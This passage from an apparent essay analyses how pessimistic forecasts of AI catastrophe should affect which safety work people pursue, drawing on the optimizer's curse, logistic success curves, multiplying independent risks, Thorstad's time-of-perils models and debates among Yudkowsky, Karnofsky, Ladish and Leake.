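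He may have overestimated the danger in the same way. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) simulates a researcher who estimates the chance of extinction from 100 different threats, with errors typically of up to a factor of 100 in either direction. The researcher overestimates the top-ranked threat by a median factor of about 60,000. I wouldn't put much weight on that number. One commenter objected that the model makes the real threats too similar and the errors too large, and with milder settings titotal's factor dropped to somewhat over 100. Another objected that several people identified AI as a danger independently, often before anyone was ranking threats. But the direction of the error still matters for the scheme-holder, whose claim that everyone is "dead anyways" also depends on an estimate that may have caught his attention because it was high.

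### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior. The statistician Andrew Gelman published a similar analysis a year later, and he recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that both papers used the same family of Bayesian methods. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued to donors that estimates should be combined with a prior in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

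Karnofsky compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handles such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. With the same adjustment, the new restaurant's average drops to 3.97 and the older one's to 4.70.

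For other estimates, the equivalent of counting reviews is to weight by reliability. Let the prior have mean *m* and variance *v*, and let the estimate be *x*, with an error of variance *w*. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the adjusted estimate is:

(*m*/*v* + *x*/*w*) ÷ (1/*v* + 1/*w*)

Dario Amodei worked out the analysis for GiveWell. It is easiest to apply to a scheme's chance of success using log odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose the prior is centred on 1% and the inventor's estimate is 40%. If the two are equally reliable, the adjusted chance is 7.6%. If the standard deviation of the inventor's error is three times that of the prior, the adjusted chance falls to 1.5%. The result always lies between the prior and the estimate, so shrinkage can't get to Yudkowsky's "0%" without a very low prior either.

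Karnofsky goes further and argues that, beyond a certain point, a bigger promise deserves *less* weight. He takes a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of *X* whose error also has a standard deviation of *X*. The formula then gives an expected value of *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. He contrasts this with people who assume a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless and think they have been cautious. They still count a promise of a million units of good as 100 units, whereas Karnofsky's formula gives about a millionth of a unit.

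That result depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim. If its standard deviation were 3 whatever the size of the claim, the adjusted value would be *X*/10, and bigger claims would always have higher adjusted values. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that one should shrink estimates, but thought that a normal prior was wrong for extreme cases like these. A prior that gave rare, enormous successes a higher probability would discount claims of such successes less.

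The choice of prior matters a great deal even for ordinary charities. Another commenter, David Barry, started from an official estimate that a type of health programme saves a life for $100, and assumed the figure came from the top 5% of such charities. A typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the costs of the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they span only a factor of 10. Karnofsky accepts that people can argue endlessly over which past cases to use for comparison, and says he would rather state an intuition openly than hide it in a formula. Nobody has a record of hundreds of attempts to make superhuman AI safe, so the 1% prior used here is also a guess.

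If every estimate is equally rough and has the same prior, shrinkage makes all the plans look less impressive but doesn't change their order. The order can change when some estimates are much rougher than others, and a clever new scheme usually has a rougher estimate than familiar work. The best response may be to get more estimates from people who reason differently. GiveWell later worked through this case and found that each additional independent estimate lets one take high claims more seriously.

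### Lost resources and harm

Yudkowsky also says that desperate schemes drain resources from more realistic work. How much they drain depends on where the resources come from. The realistic work loses nothing if a donor would otherwise have given the money to an opera house, but it may lose a lot if the scheme takes a year from one of the few people who could do either kind of work.

A planner excited about his scheme sees little reason to check it. Karnofsky imagines people who think that trying to control the weather is worth far more than anything else they could do. They would find it hard to justify diverting effort to test whether they can control it at all, although this is when a test is most useful. In the review example, the second review frees the resources committed to five schemes out of six.

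Yudkowsky also makes the stronger claim that these schemes are usually harmful, because the people who invent them dismiss counterarguments. That is plausible, since someone who ignores evidence that their scheme won't work will probably also ignore evidence that it is dangerous. But Yudkowsky gives no count of cases, so "usually" is hard to assess.

How much harm someone will accept also depends on how likely he thinks doom is. Suppose a scheme would rescue one in 200 of the worlds that would otherwise be lost, and ruin one in 1,000 of those that would otherwise survive. Someone who puts doom at 95% expects the scheme to add about 0.47 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. Someone who puts it at 10% expects the scheme to subtract 0.04 points. If the pessimist goes ahead and the 10% estimate is right, he makes everyone less safe. This can happen even when a scheme is lawful,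 and schemes that break ethical rules raise further problems.

### When low odds are too low

These arguments all push a planner's estimates down, and can push them too far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, some experts and some "superforecasters" with strong track records, made predictions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results.

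One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's model was tested under the same rules as human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. On three other tests of AI, the superforecasters gave probabilities of between 7% and 20% to the scores that AI systems achieved. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

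Yudkowsky did better on the same question. After he and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued about it in November 2021, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano published both predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, where he agreed that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if it happened, because he had given it twice the probability. An AI did win gold, but one bit is little credit, and both men had thought the win unlikely.

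This is a reason not to round 2% down to zero, but it doesn't show that low forecasts are generally too low. If someone makes forty well-calibrated forecasts of 2.5%, about one of those events should happen. The four AI questions also weren't independent, since rapid progress in language models probably explains most of the surprise. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Predicting no change beat most individual forecasters, partly because many unlikely events on the list didn't happen.

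The results are even weaker evidence about whether a *safety* scheme will work. AI companies had enormous budgets and could measure their progress on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Someone trying to make superhuman AI safe may have neither advantage, and faster progress in AI gives them less time. The results also don't show which estimate of doom they should use, because participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks.

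### Comfortable assumptions and necessary steps

Taken too far, Yudkowsky's objections would rule out almost any ambitious project, because most need several unlikely things to go right. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish agrees with much of Yudkowsky's post but dislikes its title. Like Yudkowsky, he warns against relying on "comfortable improbabilities", but he thinks it reasonable to work on something that *has* to succeed if humanity is to survive. He expects any workable plan to need several such things. A person can start on one of them even if she thinks the others probably won't come together in time.

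Suppose a plan has five independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success, which gives the whole plan a 0.243% chance. One step is persuading AI companies to cooperate. A planner who assumes that they will cooperate works on something else, and the chance of that step succeeding stays at 30%. Another planner works on persuading them and raises that chance to 40%, which raises the whole plan's chance by a third, to 0.324%. She doesn't have to believe that any of the other steps will succeed, but she still has to ask whether a gain of 0.081 percentage points is better than what she could achieve elsewhere.

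A researcher's work on one step of a plan may still be useful if that plan fails, provided other plans need the same step. Few steps, however, are necessary for every plan. Anyone who wants to build superhuman AI soon needs a method for making it safe, but humanity could survive without one for as long as governments stopped such AI from being built. Someone who says their step is essential is making a claim much like premise 2, and should be able to explain why no plan could succeed without that step.

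## Does a gloomy forecast lower the value of safety work?

Raising one step of a plan from 30% to 40% improved the whole plan's chances by a third, but this was a gain of only 0.081 percentage points. So the value of someone's work may depend on how bad things looked before they started. Safety work sounds urgent when the forecast is bad, but futile when it is very bad. Mathematical models of this question seem to contradict each other, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what a year of work achieves and what survival would be worth.

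### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky thinks the chance of success often follows a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. In his November 2017 MIRI dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that makes trading drones, and Coral is a computer security expert. The head of the company isn't worried about security, but Amber wants Coral to advise him anyway, because she thinks raising the chance that the drones are secure from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds are a million to one against, good advice might bring them to 200,000 to one, and the chance would still round to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement would raise a project's chance from 15% to about 47%.

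To find how steep the curve is, let *p* be the chance of success and *x* the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Then:

*p* = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Differentiating with respect to *x* gives the slope:

eˣ / (1 + eˣ)² = *p*(1 − *p*)

If every year of work adds the same amount to the log odds of success, a year does the most good when the probability of success is 50%. The slope of probability against log odds is 0.25 there, compared with 0.09 at 10% and 90%, about 0.01 at 1%, and about 0.0001 at 0.01%.

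Doubling the odds adds one *bit*, the unit of log odds in base 2. One bit has very different effects at different points on the curve:

| Chance of survival | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Yudkowsky measures "dignity" in these bits. He writes that a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" earns one bit of dignity. The logistic curve becomes a straight line on a graph of log odds, so people can see progress that percentages would hide. That may help them keep going, but some bits are worth far more than others. The bit that raises the chance of survival from 50% to 66.7% is worth nearly 1,700 times as much as the one that raises it from 0.01% to 0.02%.

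Yudkowsky says he fought hardest when humanity's chances seemed to be around 50%, partly burned himself out doing so, and now tries a little less hard. His effort has followed the slope. If a bit of log odds were worth the same at every probability, he would have had no reason to change how hard he worked.

Bits from different projects also add up, and when the chance of success is low, each one makes the next more valuable. Suppose ten groups each contribute one bit, starting from a 0.01% chance. The first group's bit adds 0.01 percentage points and the tenth's adds 4.4, for a final chance of 9.3%. Removing any one group would lower that to 4.9%. A group that looks useless on its own may therefore be well worth funding if nine others are at work. Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but expects only a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, and further bad news to outweigh them.

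### How gloomy a forecast has to be

Pessimism has to be extreme before the curve gets very flat. The slope is 0.09 for someone who thinks doom is 10% likely. At Soares's conditional figure of 95%, it is 0.0475, a bit more than half as steep. At the 99.5% that Yudkowsky gave the New York Times reporter, it is 0.005, an eighteenth of the slope at 10%. The curve is equally flat for an optimist who puts doom at 0.5%.

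Few people can be sure which part of the curve they are on. Suppose a pessimist is 90% confident in an argument that humanity has a 0.01% chance, but thinks the chance is 50% if the argument is wrong. The average slope across the two cases is about 0.025, or 250 times the slope at 0.01%. Nearly all the expected value of her work comes from the 10% chance that the argument is wrong, even though she thinks it is probably right.

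Karnofsky, who argued for shrinking charity estimates towards a prior, accepts the curve but thinks humanity is higher up it. In "Success without dignity", he puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. The curve is 900 times as steep at 10% as at 0.01%, so he and Yudkowsky can accept the same curve and still disagree greatly about the value of a year of work.

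Karnofsky roughly sketches how things might go well. AI systems about as capable as people might be easy to make safe, perhaps with fairly simple measures such as training some systems to find faults in others. Safe systems could then outnumber dangerous ones and help with safety research or persuading governments to act. He grants that this could fail in several ways. AI might quickly surpass human ability before anyone has built a safe system at the human level, human-level ability might be hard to get without dangerous aims, or a few dangerous systems might be able to do catastrophic damage however many safe ones there were. He considers each less than 50% likely.

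Even if each objection is probably wrong, there can be a good chance that at least one is right. If the three were independent and each had a 40% chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.6³, or about 22%, which is still above his 10%. His other argument is weaker. He says that takeover is a fairly specific event, so people who are certain of it bear the burden of proof. That is a good reason not to put survival at zero, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 10% and 0.1%.

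### When neglect makes up for a flat curve

A hopeless-looking problem may have few people working on it, and the next person may then find easy things that nobody has done. Suppose that each doubling of a field's workforce adds the same number of bits. With *N* people already at work, the next person adds an amount proportional to 1/*N*, and the value of that person's work is proportional to:

*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

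Suppose two endangered species are equally worth saving. One has a 50% chance of survival and 1,000 people trying to save it, and the other has a 1% chance. An extra person would do equal good on either if about 40 people were working on the second species, and more good on the second if fewer were. If the second species had only a 0.01% chance, its neglect would not make up for the worse odds even if only one person were working on it.

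This assumes that useful work remains. People may have left a field because they learned that the problem was intractable, or the problem may need a team of fifty before anyone can make progress. But a forecast for a problem that nobody has seriously tried to solve has little evidence behind it. Yudkowsky defends MIRI's early work partly on those grounds, saying that someone had to try in case trying was enough to solve the problem.

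### Surviving several dangers at once

Humanity may face several dangers, and surviving one is not enough if another kills everyone. With independent dangers, the chance of getting through all of them is the product of the chances of getting through each. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget in this situation and tested whether people do it. Their formula for the chance of surviving everything is the product, over all the risks, of:

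*sᵢ* + *aᵢvᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the chance of surviving risk *i* if nobody spends anything more on it, *vᵢ* is the extra money spent on it, and *aᵢ* is the risk's *addressability*, or how much each unit of money adds to that chance. Spending one unit on risk *i* multiplies humanity's overall chance of survival by 1 + *aᵢ*/*sᵢ*, so the money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to addressability. If two risks are equally addressable, the one with the lower chance of survival should come first.

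The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and an independent 40% chance of surviving another. A project that raises the 4% to 9% would improve the chance of surviving both more than a project that raises the 40% to 80%. The first would bring that chance to 3.6% (9% × 40%), and the second would bring it to 3.2% (4% × 80%).

The best way to divide a whole budget is to fund the risk with the lowest ratio until its ratio equals the next lowest, then fund both so that their ratios stay equal. For example, suppose the chances of surviving three risks are 20%, 30% and 80%, and that spending an entire $100 million on one of them would add 20, 20 or 10 percentage points. The 20% risk gets the first $50 million, which brings it to 30%. The remaining $50 million is split equally between the two risks now at 30%, which brings both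 to 35%. Humanity's overall chance of survival rises from 4.8% to 9.8%. An equal three-way split would raise it to only 8.1%.

### What people did with the money

In the first experiment, 783 American adults played the director of an organisation that reduces existential risk. Each received six problems from a set of 120. Each problem gave the probabilities of three independent disasters and how much money would reduce them. Participants divided an imaginary $100 million among the disasters to minimise the chance that any would happen.

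On average, participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is zero if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get the same amount. The optimal allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Participants did give more to risks that money could reduce cheaply, but they responded much less to how likely humanity was to survive each risk. When Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the choices, the chance of survival had only about a quarter of the weight that the optimal allocations required, while how cheaply money could reduce a risk had about four fifths.

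One explanation is that the question was badly worded for this purpose, since it described disasters happening rather than people surviving them. A second experiment described how much each investment raised the chance of avoiding the disaster. In it, 797 participants saw only those figures, and another 492 also saw the number that matters, the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance. Neither version helped. The factor seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a test question, compared with about a third in the other groups. Those who passed still departed from the optimum in much the same way.

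The 2,072 participants in the two experiments were members of the public solving abstract puzzles, and Elga and colleagues say somebody should repeat the work with policymakers. The puzzles also assumed that every dollar spent on a risk achieves as much as the last, which is rarely true. But the results suggest that people's intuitions about hopeless-looking risks can be wrong in ways that waste money. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the overall risk, so they don't have to compare the projects one by one.

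### Two conclusions that seem to conflict

Work on the most hopeless risk can achieve little, as the logistic curve suggests, and still take priority under the multiplication rule. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving AI and a 90% chance of surviving everything else, so its overall chance is 0.9%. One more bit for AI raises the overall chance to 1.78%, while one more bit for everything else raises it only to 0.95%. AI is on the flat part of the curve, but work on the other risks adds even less because its effect is multiplied by the 1% chance of surviving AI.

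The flatness matters when the alternative is good whether or not humanity survives in the long run, such as curing people who are ill now. A pessimist could consistently think that AI is the most important extinction risk to work on and that a malaria charity is a better use of her money.

Low survival odds are also no reason to fund work on a risk that the money can barely reduce. Suppose a full budget would raise the chance of surviving one danger from 1% to 1.001%. The ratio of survival chance to addressability, the gain that the full budget would bring, is then 1,000. For a danger that the same budget would take from 90% to 95%, the ratio is 18. The second should get the money, because the budget would remove almost none of the first danger.

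A high p(doom) lowers the value of work on other risks. Suppose someone's work can cut the chance of extinction by an engineered pandemic from 2% to 1%. If there were no other dangers, this would add one percentage point to humanity's chance of survival. If AI has a 95% chance of killing everyone, it adds only 0.05 points. This calculation leaves out the lives saved before AI becomes dangerous, which could easily be enough to justify the work. It also treats the risks as independent, although governments that can cooperate on AI may be better at preventing pandemics too.

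### Risk that returns every century

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that pessimism weakens the case for preventing extinction, because later centuries will have dangers of their own. His university announced this view under the headline *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Humanity has the same chance of extinction, *r*, in every century, and extinction ends all value.

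Let *F* be the expected value of the future to a humanity that has just got through this century's danger, with this century included. It has *v* already. With probability 1 − *r* it will also get through the next century's danger and be in the same position again. So:

*F* = *v* + (1 − *r*)*F*, which gives *F* = *v*/*r*

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later centuries. Humanity's chance of getting through this century rises by *fr*. The value of the work is therefore:

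*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20%, halving it raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and the future is worth five centuries on average, so the work is worth 0.5*v*. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but the future is then worth fifty centuries, so the value is still 0.5*v*. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than one century.

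If safety work lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less under a pessimistic forecast. Lowering the risk by one point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

A century of human life is still worth a great deal, and a project that cut this century's extinction risk by a tenth would be well worth paying for at most prices. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing the risk is worth *astronomically* more than other good causes. That claim depends on humanity having a very long future, which is unlikely if the chance of extinction is 20% every century.

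Thorstad tries relaxing the assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 20%, and 50*v* when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that number, the figures are 4.5*v* and 49,950*v*. Growth makes the work more valuable for everyone, but far more so for optimists. Cutting the risk in *every* century by a tenth isn't enough for a pessimist either, since it would be worth only about 0.56*v* at a risk of 20%.

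### The time of perils

Pessimists can still place a high value on safety work if they assume that risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that a young technological civilisation either learns to limit its new powers or is destroyed by them.

Suppose the danger lasts *N* centuries, with a risk of *r* in each, and that the risk then drops to a much lower level for good. Let *S* be the value of the safe future after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth:

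*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*

The first part is never more than *fv*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. With a risk of 20% in each dangerous century, a one-tenth cut in this century's risk has these values:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
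| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his own table give 16.)

So the dangerous period has to be short, and the period after it has to be almost completely safe. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and should do a lot to improve it, while the second has practically no chance of surviving the year and might as well enjoy the days she has.

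The best-developed argument for a short time of perils comes from economics. In a 2020 working paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled a society that gets richer and divides its effort between consumption and safety. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Under some conditions, this spending reduces the risk towards zero fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad objects that the model's risk comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. New safety technology can be dangerous too, because a country that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also use that ability to cause an impact. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, which pessimists say it has never done.

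He has similar doubts about the other arguments. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would cut the risk a thousandfold. Settlements on other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 this century, compared with a total risk of one in six. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth would probably threaten settlements on Mars too.

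Commenters on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* replied that permanent danger is just as odd an assumption. One pointed out that even a 0.01% risk per century leaves humanity with almost no chance of lasting ten billion years, though engineers routinely make aircraft and rockets far less likely to fail than they once were. Another argued that the risk used to be low, since humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. If it is high now, it will either stay high or fall again, and it isn't obvious that staying high is more likely. Most dangers to individual people pass; someone who is shot at and missed, for example, is usually about as safe the next week as before.

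A third commenter replied that people see a danger pass only if they survive it, and that steadily rising or slowly oscillating risk would fit the past equally well. The commenter who had argued from history accepted the point about oscillation, but still thought it unreasonable to be extremely confident that no safe period was coming.

Thorstad replied to the complaint about constant risk by saying that, in most models, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if risk keeps falling exponentially or faster. Risk doesn't have to fall that fast. If the risk in the *n*th century were 20% divided by *n*², it would go from 20% to 5% to 2.2% and so on, much more slowly than an exponential fall in the long run, and humanity would still have a 70% chance of never going extinct. But we would still need an explanation of what would push the risk down for that long.

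Thorstad concedes that even a one-in-a-million chance that a strong version of the hypothesis is true would often be enough to make the expected value of safety work astronomical again. Suppose two dangerous centuries, each with a 20% risk, are followed by a safe future worth 100 million centuries like this one. A one-in-a-million chance of that scenario adds 1.6*v* to the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, which is sixteen times what the work is worth without it. Whether such a small probability should settle the matter is a separate problem.

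### Why the reason for the gloom matters

All of these models multiply how much a piece of work raises the chance that humanity survives the present danger by how much the future is worth if it does. A forecast of doom can affect either quantity, and the effect depends on why the forecaster is gloomy.

The first quantity depends on what kind of work it is. The table shows how many percentage points four pieces of work would each add to the chance of survival:

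| What the work does | Doom 10% likely | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one point to the chance of survival | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prevents one doom in ten | 1 | 5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Doubles the odds of survival | 4.7 | 16.7 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Raises the chance of survival by a tenth of itself | 9 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

An independent safeguard that could save everyone on its own, preventing one doom in ten, is worth more when doom is more likely. Improving one step of a plan that needs every step to succeed raises the chance of survival in proportion to what it was before, so that work is worth less when doom is more likely. Someone who puts doom at 95% because nobody has installed an obvious safeguard should therefore be keen to work on one, but a person who gives the same figure because twenty separate things would all have to go right has much less to gain from fixing one of them.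 Yudkowsky's multiplied odds fall between these cases, and they give almost the same gain when doom is at 95% as at 10%.

The second quantity depends on whether the forecast is about AI in particular or humanity in general. Suppose someone thinks AI is the only great danger and that humanity would be safe for a very long time after surviving it. In Thorstad's formula, *N* is then 1, and each percentage point added to the chance of survival has the same enormous value whether doom is 10% or 95% likely. But suppose she is gloomy because she thinks people mishandle every dangerous technology, and she expects two more inventions as deadly as AI. If humanity has a 5% chance of surviving each of them, it would have only a 0.25% chance of reaching safety after surviving AI.

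*High risk, low reward* leaves AI out of this part of the argument. In a footnote, Thorstad mentions the idea that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage every other risk, but says the question is too big for the paper. For people who work on AI risk, it may be the most important question. If safe superhuman AI would protect humanity from later dangers, solving the technical problem would end the time of perils. A ban on building such AI, like the one Soares wants, would have to hold for as long as anyone could break it. It could save everyone alive today, but its longer-term value depends on what people do with the time it gives them.

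## What should people work on when success is unlikely?

A pessimist who decides that safety work is worth doing still has to choose among projects that all look likely to fail. Yudkowsky recommends preparing for good luck that nobody can foresee, while Ladish recommends planning around specific events that could still lead to success. Tamsin Leake, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), compares what people could achieve if alignment is easy with what they could achieve if it is hard. Others look for the scenarios in which extra work would make the most difference, or divide their efforts among several scenarios.

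### Preparing for luck that nobody can foresee

Yudkowsky replies to the person with the scheme mainly by describing the worlds in which humanity survives. In those worlds, people kept working on the problem as it really was until their picture of the situation turned out to be wrong in a helpful way, and they then had the resources and clear heads to take advantage of it. He calls such a surprise a *positive model violation*, or more loosely a miracle. He thinks miracles happen, but the particular one somebody is counting on is much less likely to.

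Suppose fifty different surprises could each give humanity a way out, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is about 4.9%. A plan that relies on one particular surprise has at most a 0.1% chance of success. A team that could use any of the fifty, but would succeed only one time in ten, has about a 0.5% chance.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect good surprises to outnumber bad ones. When engineers are badly wrong about a rocket, he says, it usually explodes earlier than they feared. But near the bottom of the logistic curve, where the chance of success is already close to zero, a bad surprise can't lower it much. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and a surprise will either multiply or divide the odds by eight. A good surprise raises the chance to 7.5% and a bad one lowers it to 0.13%. Even if bad surprises are twice as common, about 97%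 of humanity's total chance of survival comes from cases where the surprise is good.

When a reader of the April 2022 post asked what it meant in practice, Yudkowsky endorsed another reader's summary. According to that summary, people should keep their picture of the world as accurate as they can while they look for new ideas, and put most of their energy into ideas that would work in many different situations. If an idea depends on a miracle, it should need only one, and that one should be unusually likely. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, Yudkowsky had given a more specific example. He wanted the ability to run large machine-learning projects with people he trusted and keep the results secret. He thought that any world that got lucky would plausibly need such a team, and that nobody seemed to have one.

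That example also shows a weakness in the advice, because nobody can prepare for every kind of lucky break. A secret research team is useful if the break is technical, but not if it is a change of government.

Yudkowsky's description of the surviving worlds is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If nine in ten surviving worlds contain realistic, well-prepared people, but so do nine in ten doomed worlds, their preparation made no difference. In Karnofsky's sketch of how things might go well, human-level AI proves fairly easy to make safe, and nobody has to be especially clear-sighted. Yudkowsky may be right that preparation helps, but he needs a reason to think it is more common in surviving worlds than in doomed ones.

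### Playing to outs

Ladish takes his rule from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far enough behind will almost certainly lose if she gives in to the temptation to limit the damage and collect small gains. Instead, she should look for what players call *outs*, which are cards that would still let her win if she drew them or if her opponent failed to draw them. She should then plan for one of these outs to happen, even if it probably won't.

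Suppose a card player has 40 cards left in her deck, and two of them would win the game if she attacks with everything now. If she stays on the defensive, she is sure to lose. She should attack, because a 5% chance is better than none. This is the scheme-holder's argument, and it works here because she knows what is in her deck and can check premise 2, that nothing else would save her.

Ladish points out that the real world is much more complicated than a card game, so nobody should just wait for one particular card. He thinks people should spend much of their time looking for outs, which could mean searching for alignment methods that might work, finding exceptionally talented researchers, or developing policies that allow more time and ease the race between AI developers.

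Commenters on his post objected that people never know all their outs and may be wrong that something is an out. One commenter's example of an easily overlooked out was that the next few turns won't be as bad as the player expects. Suppose the player is only 90% sure that her opponent can finish her off. If she is wrong and has kept her defenders back, she has a 60% chance of recovering. Staying on the defensive then gives her a 6% chance of winning, and the all-out attack is a mistake.

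Another commenter worried about schemes to buy time, many of which could have terrible side effects. Someone who doesn't ask what he has missed can accept premise 2 without noticing, and such a scheme can then look sensible to him.

Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard and said he didn't know of any, so he was working on things that an out might require. He still expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, somebody will have found an out and played to it. He said that his strategy and Yudkowsky's are identical and only the mindset differs. One commenter thought that if the advice amounts to learning more about the state of the game, people should drop the slogan.

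### Comparing easy worlds with hard ones

The slogan caused confusion. Leake used "playing their outs" to mean acting as if alignment is easy because everyone is doomed if it isn't. A commenter replied that he had objected to Ladish's phrase a year earlier for this reason.

Leake calls a world *hard* if powerful AI systems with goals of their own will, by default, pursue things nobody cares about and destroy everything of value on the way. In an *easy* world, part of that picture is wrong, and saving the world is easier or even happens by default. To decide what to work on, Leake compares two products:

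*p*(hard) × the value we can get in hard worlds

*p*(easy) × the value we can get in easy worlds

Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is hard and a 20% chance that it is easy. A researcher can choose work that would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point if alignment is hard, or work that would raise it by three points if alignment is easy. The first option adds 0.8 points in expectation and the second adds 0.6. If she acts as if alignment is easy, she ignores the probabilities and chooses the second. Leake thought that hard worlds were likely enough, and that an existing plan for them seemed workable enough, to justify continuing with that plan.

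"The value we can get" has to mean the value that the work *adds*. The table shows a project that could help in either kind of world:

| | Easy worlds | Hard worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 60% |
| Survival without the project | 90% | 2% |
| Survival if the project aims at these worlds | 91% | 4% |
| Gain in humanity's overall chance | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |

Nearly all the survival in this example happens in easy worlds, but the project does three times as much good if it focuses on hard ones. If it could raise survival in hard worlds only from 2% to 2.1%, however, it would do more good in easy worlds.

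Leake also says that people should cooperate with their counterfactual selves, the versions of them in other possible worlds. This can be read as advice about policies, because if everyone who finds the problem hard switches to an easier version, nobody would work on the real problem in the worlds where it is hard.

The comparison depends on the probabilities, and many of Leake's readers disagreed about those. One argued that a recent training method, which uses human feedback from the earliest stage of training rather than adding it at the end, had solved almost every alignment problem. Another agreed that the method was promising but said it didn't address the deeper problem, because developers would go on to train the same models to act as agents. Leake was also judging a favourite plan, and people tend to overrate their own plans, so the estimate of its value in hard worlds may be too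 high.

### Where effort changes the most

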